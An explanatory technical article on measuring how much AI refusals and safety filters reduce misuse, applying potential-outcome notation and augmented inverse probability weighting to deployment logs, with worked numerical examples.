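# Estimating how much AI refusals and safety filters reduce misuse: doubly robust methods on deployment logs

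## Why comparing misuse with and without a filter misleads

Companies try to keep their large language models from helping people do harm by training them to refuse some requests and adding separate filters. When they change one of these safeguards, they want to know how much misuse the change prevented. This is a causal question, but usually the only evidence is logs of ordinary use, where no one randomly assigned which conversations got the new safeguard.

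Statisticians have long worked with records like that, mostly in medicine and economics. One of their standard tools is augmented inverse probability weighting (AIPW), which corrects a prediction of harm using information about how likely each conversation was to get the safeguard. An AIPW estimate can equal the true effect, but only under assumptions that chatbot traffic may not meet. Simply comparing the misuse rates with and without the filter can get the size of the effect badly wrong, and even its sign.

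Launch dates now depend on judgements about filters. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the passage.

### What the log holds

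A deployment log records the prompts people sent to a model in real use, the model's responses, any filter's decisions, and data about the account. Logs differ considerably in what they keep. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) studied whether users leave after a refusal, using two public collections of chatbot conversations. WildChat includes the exact model version, the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words, and a scrambled internet address that can stand in for the user. LMSYS-Chat-1M has no user identifier and doesn't include the randomness settings, which users could change.

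A developer's own log is richer but incomplete. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* describes a rule, in force since 9 June 2026, under which the company keeps prompts and outputs from its most capable line of models for 30 days, even for organisations that previously had an agreement to store nothing. Its reason is that some attacks show up only across many requests, as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt hoping that one will work. Anthropic soon loosened the rule. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a system that stores the data in cloud infrastructure under the customer's control, and promised eligible customers zero retention on two models until the system was ready. By 23 November, enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers (Bonifacic, 2026, *Anthropic softens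 its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*). The conversations this removes from the central log are mostly those of large organisations, which are not a random sample of all users.

Privacy rules also reduce the remaining data. Before OpenAI searched about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations for undesired model behaviour, it removed the identifiers that linked them to accounts. It used only traffic from people who allow their data to be used for model improvement. An analyst with this dataset could not tell whether two harmful conversations came from the same person.

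### Refusals, filters and how they reach users

A refusal is a response in which the model declines. A filter is a separate classifier or rule that blocks a prompt before the model sees it, or a response before the user does. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) distinguishes the two by classifying each of 970 test prompts as answered, refused by the model, blocked at input, or blocked at output. The filter was Jev, a model that returns a probability for whatever judgement a developer specifies, and it guarded a small open model. Alone, the small model answered 527 of the 720 prompts labelled harmful (73.2%). With Jev screening prompts, it answered 17 (2.4%). Of 250 harmless prompts, many of which contained alarming vocabulary, the number left unanswered rose from 3 to 27, and Jev blocked 24 of those 27. A log with a single "declined" field would not show whether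 the model or the filter stopped a prompt.

In deployment, safeguards are rarely assigned at random; they may depend on the prompt or the account. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes safeguards that send queries on some topics to a weaker model, on average in under 5% of sessions. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) lists certain cybersecurity, biology and chemistry requests among them, along with attempts to copy the model's abilities. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model, but everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

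Other changes reach everybody on one date, or region by region. Fable 5 returned to the market on about 1 July 2026 with a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the classifier blocked the technique behind recent US export controls "in over 99% of cases". Five weeks later, Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Comparing misuse before and after either date would mix the effect of the filter with the effects of everything else that changed that summer, including who was using the model and what they had read about it in the news.

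The standard remedy is an A/B test, which splits traffic at random between two versions. Kireyev notes that such tests are routine for chatbots. But testing a refusal policy means deliberately answering risky prompts that the policy would refuse, because the two versions differ only on those prompts. Businesses that build on another company's model through its API have no setting to randomise, and nobody can run an experiment on a 2023 model that is no longer in service. A company that has just closed a hole in its safeguards will also not want to leave it open for a random half of its users.

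Developers can test a new filter without affecting users by running it in shadow, where it scores live traffic but takes no action. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this in *Constitutional Classifiers++* and found that the new filter flagged 0.05% of production traffic. That figure measures how often the filter would step in, but not how much harmful output it would prevent, which depends on what the model would have answered and what the user would have done next.

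### Two outcomes, one of them visible

Cognetti and Krishnamachari could measure their filter's effect by comparing counts because they had the outcome of every prompt under every configuration. They also warn that benchmark prompts may not resemble production traffic, which is the reason to use logs. Each logged conversation, however, happened only once, under one configuration.

The standard notation starts from that gap. Let T = 1 if the new filter covered a conversation (treatment) and T = 0 if it did not (control). To be covered means that the filter was switched on, whether or not it blocked anything. Let Y = 1 if the user received a harmful output anywhere in the conversation, and Y = 0 otherwise. Every conversation then has two potential outcomes: Y(1), what would happen with the filter, and Y(0), what would happen without it. The log shows Y(1) for treated conversations and Y(0)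 for the rest, never both for one conversation. The average treatment effect, or ATE, is the mean difference over all of them:

ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)],

where E stands for an average. A negative ATE means that the filter reduces misuse. The naive comparison computes something else, E[Y | T = 1] − E[Y | T = 0], the misuse rate among treated conversations minus the rate among control conversations. (The vertical bar means "among those with".) The two quantities differ whenever there is a confounder, something that influences both which conversations get the filter and which turn out harmful.

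A conversation's covariates X are its recorded features. The propensity score e(x) = P(T = 1 | X = x) is the probability that a conversation with covariates x gets the filter. The outcome model predicts harm from the covariates separately in each group, with m1(x) = E[Y | T = 1, X = x] for treated conversations and m0(x) = E[Y | T = 0, X = x] for controls.

### An invented example

Suppose a log holds 100,000 conversations, 80,000 low-risk and 20,000 high-risk. The developer turned on a new filter first for the accounts it was most worried about, so the filter covers 25% of the low-risk conversations and 75% of the high-risk ones. The filter halves the misuse rate per conversation in both groups.

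| | Low-risk | High-risk | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with the filter | 20,000 | 15,000 | 35,000 |
| Misuse rate with the filter | 0.5% | 10% | 4.57% |
| Harmful conversations with the filter | 100 | 1,500 | 1,600 |
| Conversations without the filter | 60,000 | 5,000 | 65,000 |
| Misuse rate without the filter | 1% | 20% | 2.46% |
| Harmful conversations without the filter | 600 | 1,000 | 1,600 |

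Each group contains 1,600 harmful conversations, but the group with the filter is little more than half the size of the other. The misuse rate is therefore 4.57% with the filter and 2.46% without it, so the filter seems to add 2.1 percentage points of misuse. It actually reduces misuse everywhere. The misuse rate would be 2.4% if the filter covered all 100,000 conversations and 4.8% if it covered none, so the ATE is −2.4 percentage points.

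A short piece of algebra locates the error. The naive difference always splits into two parts:

E[Y | T = 1] − E[Y | T = 0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1] + (E[Y(0) | T = 1] − E[Y(0) | T = 0]).

The first part is the filter's average effect on the conversations that got it, known as the ATT. Without the filter, those 35,000 conversations would have included 200 harmful low-risk ones and 3,000 harmful high-risk ones, or 9.14%. With it, 4.57% were harmful, so this part is −4.57 points. The second part is the gap in misuse that would have existed between the two groups even if nobody had switched the filter on, which is 9.14% minus 2.46%, or 6.68 points. The two parts add up to the misleading difference of 2.1 points.

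The error can also favor the filter. If the developer had started with its safest customers, so that the filter covered 75% of low-risk conversations and 25% of high-risk ones, the misuse rates would be 1.23% with the filter and 9.14% without. The naive estimate of the reduction would then be 7.9 percentage points, more than three times the true figure.

Risk type is the only confounder here, so adjusting for it is enough. There are two ways to do so, one of which uses the outcome model. The filter lowers the misuse rate by 0.5 points among low-risk conversations and by 10 points among high-risk ones. Weighting these effects by each type's share of all traffic gives 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × (−10) = −2.4 points.

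The other way uses the propensity score e(x), which is 0.25 for low-risk conversations and 0.75 for high-risk ones. Each conversation with the filter gets the weight 1/e(x), so that it also represents similar conversations without the filter. The 100 harmful low-risk conversations with the filter count four times each and the 1,500 high-risk ones count one and a third times each, which makes 400 + 2,000 = 2,400, or 2.4% of the whole log. Conversations without the filter get the weight 1/(1 − e(x)), and the harmful ones add up to 800 + 4,000 = 4,800, or 4.8%. The difference is again −2.4 percentage points. AIPW combines the two calculations.

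### Prompts do not come in two types

Real logs don't label conversations as high-risk, so analysts have to infer risk from the text. In a test by Cognetti and Krishnamachari, Jev gave "How do I best choke an opponent in Judo?" a harmfulness score of 0.88 and "How do I snipe a local politician?" a score of 0.47, although their benchmark lists the judo question as safe and the other as unsafe. An analyst who sorted conversations by that score would misclassify some of them.

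Modest errors in sorting conversations by risk can bias the estimate substantially. If the analyst's label in the original example mistakenly marks one in five high-risk conversations, at random, as low-risk, the "low-risk" group holds 84,000 conversations. Within that group, the filter again appears to increase misuse, with 400 harmful conversations out of 23,000 with the filter (1.74%) and 800 out of 61,000 without it (1.31%). The adjusted estimate for the whole log is about −1.2 percentage points, half the true effect, and the analyst can't detect the error from the calculation alone.

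Sorting prompts into finer cells soon leaves too few conversations in each cell to compare. Kireyev describes each opening prompt by 1,025 numbers, of which 1,024 form an embedding (a neural network's numerical representation of the text) and the last is a moderation score for risk. At that level of detail, hardly any two differently worded prompts match exactly, so the analyst can't compare filtered and unfiltered conversations within cells and has to train models that estimate e(x), m1(x) and m0(x) from similar prompts.

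An estimate built this way equals the true effect only if six premises hold. First, the analyst has defined the effect exactly, including the units, the versions of the safeguard and the kind of harm, so that each treated unit's recorded outcome is its Y(1) and each control's is its Y(0). Second, the learned models are accurate enough, which for AIPW means that in the limit of large samples either the propensity score or the outcome model is right. Third, the log contains every confounder, so that among units with the same covariates treatment is unrelated to the potential outcomes (unconfoundedness, {Y(0), Y(1)} ⊥ T | X). Fourth, units of every kind could have been treated or untreated (overlap, 0 < e(x) < 1). Fifth, one unit's treatment does not change another unit's outcome (no interference), as it could if a blocked user tried again in a conversation the safeguard doesn't cover. Sixth,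 the grader, the model or person who labels the logged responses, identifies harmful outputs correctly both with and without the filter.

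## What counts as the effect of a refusal or filter change

In the invented example, treatment meant that the new filter was on for a conversation. People often mean something else by the effect of a safeguard, and it is easy to use an estimate of one effect to answer a question about another.

"Effect" may refer to the effect of a single refusal, which is the difference between what happens after the model declines a request and what would have happened if it had answered. Kireyev estimates an effect of this kind, but on whether users keep chatting rather than on misuse.

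The effect may also refer to a single filter block. Without the block, the model behind the filter might have refused anyway. In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's test, the unguarded model left 193 of the 720 harmful prompts unanswered, so blocking those prompts would not have prevented any answers.

The effect may instead mean the effect of a policy change, which replaces one decision rule with another across all traffic. Most messages get the same decision under both rules. For example, the model answers a request for a soup recipe and declines a blatant request for bomb-making instructions either way. Only prompts near the boundary between allowed and disallowed get a different decision. Developers choose between policies, and the average effect of past refusals is a poor guide to the effect of changing the policy.

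### Averages over different conversations

The filter in the example halves misuse among both low-risk and high-risk conversations, but the ATE is −2.4 percentage points and the ATT, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1], is about −4.6 points. Both figures are correct, but they suit different decisions. The ATT is larger in magnitude because high-risk conversations, which have more misuse to remove, make up 43% of the conversations with the filter but only 20% of all traffic.

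| Comparison | Conversations averaged over | Effect on misuse rate (points) | Harmful conversations prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter everywhere against filter nowhere (ATE) | 100,000 | −2.4 | 2,400 |
| What the filter has done so far (ATT) | 35,000 | −4.6 | 1,600 |
| Extending the filter to the rest | 65,000 | −1.2 | 800 |
| Conversations in which the filter blocked something | 4,000 | −40 | 1,600 |

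A developer deciding whether to extend the filter to the remaining 65,000 conversations needs the figure of −1.2 points. Anyone who applied the ATT to them would expect to prevent about 2,970 harmful conversations, nearly four times the true 800. The ATT is too large for these conversations because the filter already covers most of the high-risk ones.

The bottom row adds the assumption that the filter stepped in during 4,000 of the conversations it covered and made no difference to the others. To estimate the effect in those 4,000 conversations directly, an analyst would have to find the control conversations in which the filter would have stepped in. An ordinary log doesn't identify them, but the developer can find them by running the filter in shadow mode on the control traffic.

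### Moving the boundary

Zhou and Opacic (2022), in *Marginal Interventional Effects*, point out that real policies often change treatment only for a small group near "the margin of participation", so the average treatment effect (ATE) and the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) can both mislead. Their example is an outreach programme that draws more students into college. If those additional students gain much more from college than others do, both averages understate what the programme achieves.

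The error can be very large for filters. For example, a filter might block every message with a risk score above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Out of 100,000 messages, it blocks 2,000, and 60% of those would otherwise have drawn a harmful answer, so it prevents 1,200 harmful answers. If the developer lowered the threshold to 0.6, the filter would block another 3,000 messages, but only 5% of these, or 150, would have drawn a harmful answer. Of the remaining 95,000 messages, 0.1%, or 95, draw a harmful answer.

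The existing blocks prevent 0.6 harmful answers each, on average. Multiplying that by 3,000 new blocks gives a predicted reduction of 1,800 harmful answers, twelve times the real reduction. Averaged over all 100,000 messages, a block would prevent about 0.014 harmful answers. Using that average instead gives a predicted reduction of 43, less than a third of the real one.

Zhou and Opacic define a measure that avoids both errors, the interventional effect. Write T for whether the current rule blocks a message and Y for whether the user gets a harmful answer to it, and mark the same quantities under the new rule with an asterisk:

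IE = (E[Y*] − E[Y]) / (E[T*] − E[T]).

For the lower threshold, this ratio is −150 divided by 3,000, or −0.05 per additional block. *Extrapolating LATE with Weak IVs* (2025) distinguishes this kind of ratio from its numerator, the total effect E[Y* − Y], which here is −0.15 percentage points of all messages. A developer needs both, because the total measures how much harm the new threshold prevents, while the ratio measures how much each additional block prevents on average. Here, 19 of every 20 newly blocked messages would not have drawn a harmful answer.

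The ratio is easy to interpret only when every change goes in one direction. Suppose the developer retrains the filter instead. The new version blocks 800 messages that used to pass, 100 of which would have drawn harmful answers, and releases 700 that it used to block, 20 of which now draw harmful answers. Harmful answers fall by 80 and blocks rise by 100, so the formula gives −0.8 per additional block, although only one in eight of the newly blocked messages would have drawn a harmful answer. The definition allows changes in both directions, but the denominator is then the net change in blocks, 100, rather than the 1,500 messages whose handling changed.

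A filter with a fixed threshold produces good evidence about messages right at the threshold, since a message that scores just above it closely resembles one that scores just below. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, used this similarity to study 412 million Facebook comments, but caution that they could measure effects only at the thresholds Facebook was using. Dong and Lewbel (2015), in *Identifying the Effect of Changing the Policy Threshold in Regression Discontinuity Models*, show how to estimate effects slightly away from the threshold. The jump in the outcome at the threshold gives the effect there, and the difference between the outcome's slopes on either side gives the rate at which the effect changes with the score. If blocking a message that scores 0.80 prevents 0.20 harmful answers on average, and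 this figure drops by 0.01 for each 0.01 decrease in score, then blocking one that scores 0.78 should prevent about 0.18.

This works for small changes to the threshold, and only if they don't alter the relation between score and effect. Dong and Lewbel call that condition local policy invariance. It would fail if users learned the new threshold and worded their requests to score below it.

### The part that is true by definition

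Part of a block's effect needs no estimating. Let the unit be a single message, and let Y = 1 if the user receives a harmful output in reply to it. If a filter blocks the message, the user receives no answer, so Y(1) = 0 whatever the message was. The average effect on blocked messages is therefore

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1] = −P(Y(0) = 1 | T = 1),

which is minus the probability that the withheld answer would have been harmful. It can't be positive. A developer who reports that blocking reduced harmful outputs among blocked messages has reported little more than the meaning of the word "block".

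The developer still doesn't know whether the answer would have been harmful. If the filter blocked the prompt before it reached the model, there is no answer to grade, so the developer has to predict one or produce one by replay (running the logged prompt again without the filter). If the filter blocked the model's response instead, a grader can read that response, provided the log kept the text.

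None of this applies to whole conversations, where having the filter on doesn't guarantee Y(1) = 0, because filters miss some harmful content and users send more than one message. In the two-type example, 4.57% of conversations with the filter on were still harmful. It also doesn't apply to outcomes such as Kireyev's, since a user can stay or leave after a refusal.

### Harm blocked, harm allowed, and what users do next

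A policy change can prevent or add harm in several ways, and they call for different evidence. Let B_old and B_new equal 1 if the old or the new rule blocks a message, and let H = 1 if the unblocked reply would be harmful. Then, as a share of messages,

misuse prevented = P(B_old = 0, B_new = 1, H = 1) − P(B_old = 1, B_new = 0, H = 1) + L.

In words, this is harm newly blocked, minus harm newly allowed, plus L, the harm avoided because users behave differently afterwards. L is negative if their later behaviour adds harm. For the retrained filter, the effect in messages is 100 − 20 + L. If 50 of the 100 blocked users rephrase and get what they wanted, L is −50 and the filter prevents a net 30 harmful outputs. If instead 50 of them give up, and each would otherwise have gone on to get one more harmful answer, L is +50 and the filter prevents a net 130.

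A developer can estimate the harm newly blocked and newly allowed by examining the messages on which the two rules disagree. L is harder to estimate because it concerns messages that people send under only one of the rules. A causal analysis of logs can help most with estimating L.

*Endogenous Selection and Spillovers* (2026) similarly splits the effect of policies that bring more people into a treatment. The direct effect is the gain to the people the policy brings in, with their neighbours' treatment held at the old level. The spillover effect is the gain from the change in the neighbours' treatment. For a chatbot, L would include such spillovers, as when one user tells others which wording gets through, but it would also include the same person's later messages.

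Deleting comments on Facebook substantially changed users' later behaviour. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied users with no recent violations whose comment scored close to the deletion threshold. Over the next seven days, deletion reduced the number of their comments that Facebook hid or deleted by 0.12, compared with an average of 0.23 for users just below the threshold. They also posted 4.6 fewer comments that week, compared with an average of 13. The effect on posting faded within four weeks, but the fall in rule-breaking lasted. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, other participants also broke the rules less after a deletion. Hiding a comment, which makes it less visible without removing it, had no detectable effect on any of these outcomes.

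These effects may differ in size or sign for chatbots. Facebook sent a warning with each deletion and suspended repeat offenders for a day. A chatbot user who is refused still lacks what they asked for and can often try again without penalty.

### Messages, users and harm outside the product

The size of an effect also depends on whether the analyst counts users or messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the shares are 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. These are rates of distress, but the same gap can arise with misuse, because one qualifying message among many is enough to count a user.

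Message-level misuse can fall steeply while user-level misuse stays the same. Suppose 10,000 users send a million messages in a month, and 1,000 of them each ask for the same dangerous instructions in five wordings, one per message. Without a filter, the model answers every time, producing 5,000 harmful outputs, or 0.5% of messages. A new filter blocks four of the five wordings. The message-level rate falls by 80%, to 0.1%, but each of the 1,000 users still gets the instructions, so the misuse rate per user-month is 10% before and after. The rate per conversation falls by 80% if each user tries each wording in a new conversation, but doesn't change if each user makes all five attempts in one conversation.

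If the filter instead misses each attempt independently with probability 0.2, the share of these users who succeed at least once is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The filter then reduces the share who succeed by 33%, far less than the 80% of attempts it blocks.

The right unit depends on the harm. For abusive messages, each additional output may do more damage, so it makes sense to count messages. For weapon instructions, one good answer may be enough, so the user-month is closer to what matters. The developer ultimately cares about harm outside the product, which the log doesn't contain. A user may never act on the instructions they receive, or may find them elsewhere after a refusal.

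Graders can at least judge how much help an output gives. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour around whether a response would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". It also reports that the new safety training made the remaining failures less severe. A binary outcome misses that improvement because mildly harmful and disastrous answers both count as 1.

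Developers often report relative reductions, which do not show how many harmful outputs a safeguard prevents. Cutting misuse by 65% prevents 6,500 harmful outputs per million if the starting rate is 1%, but 65 if it is 0.01%. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 cut undesired responses in production by 65%, both in challenging mental-health conversations and in those about suicide and self-harm, but did not give the rates before and after. It did give them for its deliberately difficult test sets, where the failure rate fell from 73% to 8% on mental health (65 points, or 89%) and from 23% to 9% on suicide and self-harm (14 points, or 61%). Readers therefore cannot infer the absolute reduction from the relative one, or the reverse, and a relative reduction on a test set may not match the one in real traffic. Publishing the misuse rates with and without the safeguard lets readers calculate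 either reduction.

### One label, several treatments

Y(1) is well defined only if "treated" means one thing. A log's "refused" label may cover a one-line apology, a long explanation, a pointer to safer help, or a partial answer. Yuan and colleagues trained their model to respond with a direct answer, a "safe-completion" that stays general and leaves out operational detail, or a refusal with a redirection. A grader could label the safe-completion either "answered" or "refused". If it is labeled "refused", we can no longer set Y(1) = 0 by definition, because a partial answer can still give away too much.

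Users react differently to these versions. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 participants evaluated 3,840 query-response pairs, and partial compliance reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with flat refusals. In one of Kireyev's datasets, terse refusals reduced continued conversations more than long ones did. It isn't known whether misuse follows the same pattern. If it does, a developer could change the amount of misuse without moving the refusal boundary. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps that boundary fixed and steers refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives. If it blocks and allows the same messages as before, any effect on misuse has to come through L.

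The standard treatment of this problem is by VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*. They write a potential outcome as Y(a, k), where a is the treatment and k is the version of it. Surgery is their running example, with the surgeon as the version. They show that an analyst who doesn't know the versions can still estimate

E[Y(1, K1)] − E[Y(0, K0)],

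where K1 is the version a unit would get if treated and K0 the version it would get if not. This compares treating everyone with treating no one, with each unit getting whichever version current practice would assign to it.

This approach requires the analyst to adjust for more confounders. They include anything that influences both who gets treated and which version they get, even if it affects the outcome in no other way. In the surgery example, a patient's health plan might influence both whether they have the operation and who performs it. In a regional rollout, a user's country could determine both whether the new filter covers them and the language of the refusal.

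This extra requirement does not apply to the ATT if the control condition has only one version. That is plausible when every control conversation ran on the same model with the same older filter, but not when the treatment is a refusal and the control is "anything else", since answers vary at least as much as refusals do.

When refusals come in several versions, even a correct estimate describes the effect of the current mix. Suppose 10% of users who get a terse refusal later extract the harmful output anyway, compared with 4% of those who get a redirection, and the two groups are otherwise alike. If 80% of refusals are terse and the rest are redirections, the log shows an average of 8.8%. A developer who switched entirely to redirections would see 4%, which can't be predicted from the average alone. VanderWeele and Hernan add that a treatment can beat the control on average even though some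 rarely used version of the control would beat the treatment if everyone received it.

A usable estimand therefore specifies the two versions being compared, the unit, and the harm. For example, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August. Among accounts that used the model in the five weeks before the cut, the estimand might be the share that received dangerous help with biology under the July safeguards minus the share that would have received it under the August ones.

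## The AIPW estimator and double robustness

A log records Y(1) only for conversations that had the filter, so estimating E[Y(1)], one of the two means in the ATE, requires accounting for the rest. Survey statisticians have the same problem when people don't return a questionnaire. They can predict the missing answers or give more weight to answers from people similar to those who didn't respond, and AIPW does both.

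### Regression, weighting and their combination

Write τ for the ATE and n for the number of conversations, and let a hat mark an estimate, so that ê(x) is the analyst's estimate of the propensity score e(x). The outcome regression estimator predicts misuse with and without the filter for every conversation i in the log, then averages the difference:

τ̂_reg = (1/n) Σ [m̂1(Xi) − m̂0(Xi)].

The estimate depends on the predictions, which are least reliable where the log has the least data. If the filter covered nearly all high-risk accounts, the analyst has very few unfiltered high-risk conversations to fit m̂0 to, so its predictions for high-risk conversations mostly extrapolate from ordinary traffic.

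Inverse probability weighting (IPW), the second calculation in the two-type example, needs no predictions of harm:

τ̂_ipw = (1/n) Σ [Ti Yi / ê(Xi) − (1 − Ti) Yi / (1 − ê(Xi))].

The accuracy of the estimate here depends on ê. A filtered conversation with an estimated propensity of 0.001 gets a weight of 1,000, so one harmful output in such a conversation can change the estimate substantially.

AIPW starts from the regression and uses the weights to correct its mistakes. For filtered conversations, the analyst can see how far the prediction missed, because the log contains Yi. The miss, Yi − m̂1(Xi), is the residual. Filtered conversations aren't typical of the log, so their average residual doesn't measure the model's average error, but dividing each residual by ê(Xi) makes them represent all the traffic. The estimate of E[Y(1)] is then

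(1/n) Σ [m̂1(Xi) + Ti (Yi − m̂1(Xi)) / ê(Xi)].

Doing the same for the controls and subtracting gives each conversation a score,

ψi = m̂1(Xi) − m̂0(Xi) + Ti (Yi − m̂1(Xi)) / ê(Xi) − (1 − Ti)(Yi − m̂0(Xi)) / (1 − ê(Xi)),

and the AIPW estimate of the ATE is the average score.

A single score means little on its own. With correct models in the two-type example, a harmful high-risk conversation without the filter scores −0.10 − 0.80/0.25 = −3.3, and a harmless one scores −0.10 + 0.20/0.25 = 0.7. The scores of the 1,000 harmful and 4,000 harmless conversations in that cell average −0.10, which is the filter's true effect on high-risk traffic.

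For the ATT, the analyst doesn't need to model misuse with the filter, since the log contains Y(1) for every treated conversation. If p is the treated share of the log, the score is

φi = [Ti − (1 − Ti) ê(Xi) / (1 − ê(Xi))] × (Yi − m̂0(Xi)) / p.

The weight ê/(1 − ê) makes the controls resemble the treated conversations. In the example, the weight is 3 for high-risk controls and 1/3 for low-risk ones. If m̂0 is correct, the control residuals sum to zero and the average score is −4.57 points, as before.

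The basic idea first appeared in survey statistics. In 1976, Cassel, Särndal and Wretman proposed adding weighted residuals to a regression estimate, for surveys whose designers knew each person's chance of inclusion. Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao independently developed a more general version in 1994, for regressions with missing data. In 1999, Scharfstein, Rotnitzky and Robins published the double robustness result, which is that the estimate converges to the truth in large samples if either the propensity score or the outcome model is right. Bang and Robins recommended such estimators for routine use in 2005 because they give the analyst two chances of a nearly correct answer.

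Some companies now use AIPW estimators routinely. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (Chou, Alexandre et al., 2026) describes a Netflix package in which an AI agent computes the score ψi and checks the results. Netflix has used the package for more than 100 analyses a month since its release in June.

### The standard error

Because the estimate is an average of scores, its standard error is simple to compute: the standard deviation of the scores divided by √n. (For the ATT, the analyst first subtracts Ti τ̂_ATT / p from each score.) When both models are right, the variance in large samples is 1/n times

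V = E[σ1²(X)/e(X) + σ0²(X)/(1 − e(X)) + (m1(X) − m0(X) − τ)²].

Here σ1²(X) and σ0²(X) are the variances of Y(1) and Y(0) among conversations with the same covariates. For a yes-or-no outcome they are m1(1 − m1) and m0(1 − m0). No estimator that relies on equally weak assumptions about the two models can have a smaller variance in large samples.

In the two-type example, V is about 0.18, so with 100,000 conversations the standard error is 0.13 percentage points and the 95% interval runs from −2.66 to −2.14 percentage points. About 71% of that variance comes from the 5,000 high-risk conversations without the filter, where misuse is common and each conversation has a weight of four. Logging another 50,000 low-risk conversations would barely narrow the interval for the high-risk effect. Logging more unfiltered high-risk conversations would narrow it a lot, but developers want those conversations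 least.

This calculation treats conversations as independent, but one person may have many. Musambi and Fokoué (2026), in *Cross-Fitted Doubly Robust Estimation with Student-t Outcome Engines*, had the same problem with records of mass drug treatment for schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Their 1,485 treatment rounds came from only 362 health zones. They used a standard error that adds up the scores within each zone before squaring. With G groups, it is

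SE = (1/n) √{ G/(G − 1) × Σg [Σ(i in g) (ψi − τ̂)]² }.

In a deployment log, the group would be the account. If each account had ten conversations that always turned out alike, the simple formula would give a standard error too small by a factor of √10, or about three. An analyst can't correct for this in a log stripped of account identifiers, such as the one OpenAI searched.

### Why one correct model is enough

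The proof takes only a few lines. Treat ê and m̂1 as fixed functions, right or wrong, and average the treated part of the score over conversations with the same covariates X. A share e of them had the filter, and their average outcome is m1, so the average is

m̂1 + e(m1 − m̂1)/ê.

Under unconfoundedness, the correct answer for these conversations is m1. Subtracting it and averaging over the whole log gives

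bias of the estimate of E[Y(1)] = E[(e − ê)(m1 − m̂1)/ê].

The same steps for the controls give

bias of the estimate of E[Y(0)] = E[(ê − e)(m0 − m̂0)/(1 − ê)],

and the bias of the ATE is the difference between the two.

Each bias is an average of products of the propensity error, e − ê, and an outcome model's error. The bias is therefore zero if the estimated propensity is right for every conversation, however wrong the outcome models are. It is also zero if the outcome models are right, even if the estimated propensity is wrong, as long as ê stays strictly between 0 and 1. For the ATT, the bias involves a similar product of the errors in ê and m̂0.

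Because the bias is the product of the two models' errors, it is also small when both models are slightly wrong, as they usually are. Suppose ê is 10% too low everywhere and m̂1 is 10% too high. Regression alone then overstates the misuse rate with the filter by 10%, and weighting alone overstates it by 11%, but the AIPW estimate is only about 1% too low. There is no bias if the models err on different conversations, for example if the propensity model is wrong only about coding requests and the outcome models are wrong only about biology requests.

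However, the formula divides by ê and 1 − ê, so the product of two modest errors can become very large when an estimated propensity is close to 0 or 1.

### The example worked four ways

The two-type example illustrates each case. The correct propensities are 0.25 for low-risk conversations and 0.75 for high-risk ones. A constant propensity model assigns 0.35 to every conversation, which is the share of logged conversations that had the filter. A constant outcome model leaves out risk and predicts each group's average misuse rate, 4.57% with the filter and 2.46% without.

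| Propensity | Outcome model | Misuse with filter (%) | Misuse without (%) | Estimated ATE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Constant | 2.40 | 4.80 | −2.40 |
| Constant | Right | 2.40 | 4.80 | −2.40 |
| Constant | Constant | 4.57 | 2.46 | +2.11 |
| 0.3 and 0.6 | Constant | 3.21 | 3.40 | −0.19 |

With the correct propensity and the constant outcome model, AIPW uses weighted residuals to correct the model's predictions. Among the 20,000 low-risk conversations with the filter, the model predicts 914 harmful ones and the log has 100, so the residuals sum to −814. Among the 15,000 high-risk ones, it predicts 686 and the log has 1,500, so they sum to +814. Dividing each sum by the probability of having the filter gives −814/0.25 = −3,257 and 814/0.75 = 1,086. The total is −2,171, or −2.17% of the log, which lowers the estimated misuse rate with the filter from 4.57% to 2.40%. Without the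 filter, the residuals sum to −877 for low-risk conversations and +877 for high-risk ones. Their weighted total is −877/0.75 + 877/0.25 = 2,338, which raises the estimated rate from 2.46% to 4.80%.

With the constant propensity and the right outcome model, the AIPW estimate equals the regression estimate, −2.4 points. The outcome model predicts 100 harmful conversations in the first cell, and the log has 100. Its predictions also match the log in the other three cells, so the residuals sum to zero within each cell and the correction is zero whatever the cells' weights.

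When the outcome and propensity models are both constant, the residuals of −814 and +814 get the same weight and cancel, as do those of −877 and +877. The estimate is then 4.57 − 2.46, the naive comparison that AIPW was meant to avoid.

The last row is the most realistic because its propensity model captures that risky conversations get the filter more often but underestimates how much more often. The correction with the filter is −814/0.3 + 814/0.6 = −1,357, which gives 4.57 − 1.36 = 3.21%. Without it, the correction is −877/0.7 + 877/0.4 = 940, which gives 2.46 + 0.94 = 3.40%. The bias formulas give +0.81 points for the rate with the filter and −1.40 for the rate without it, and the difference between these biases is the estimate's 2.21-point error.

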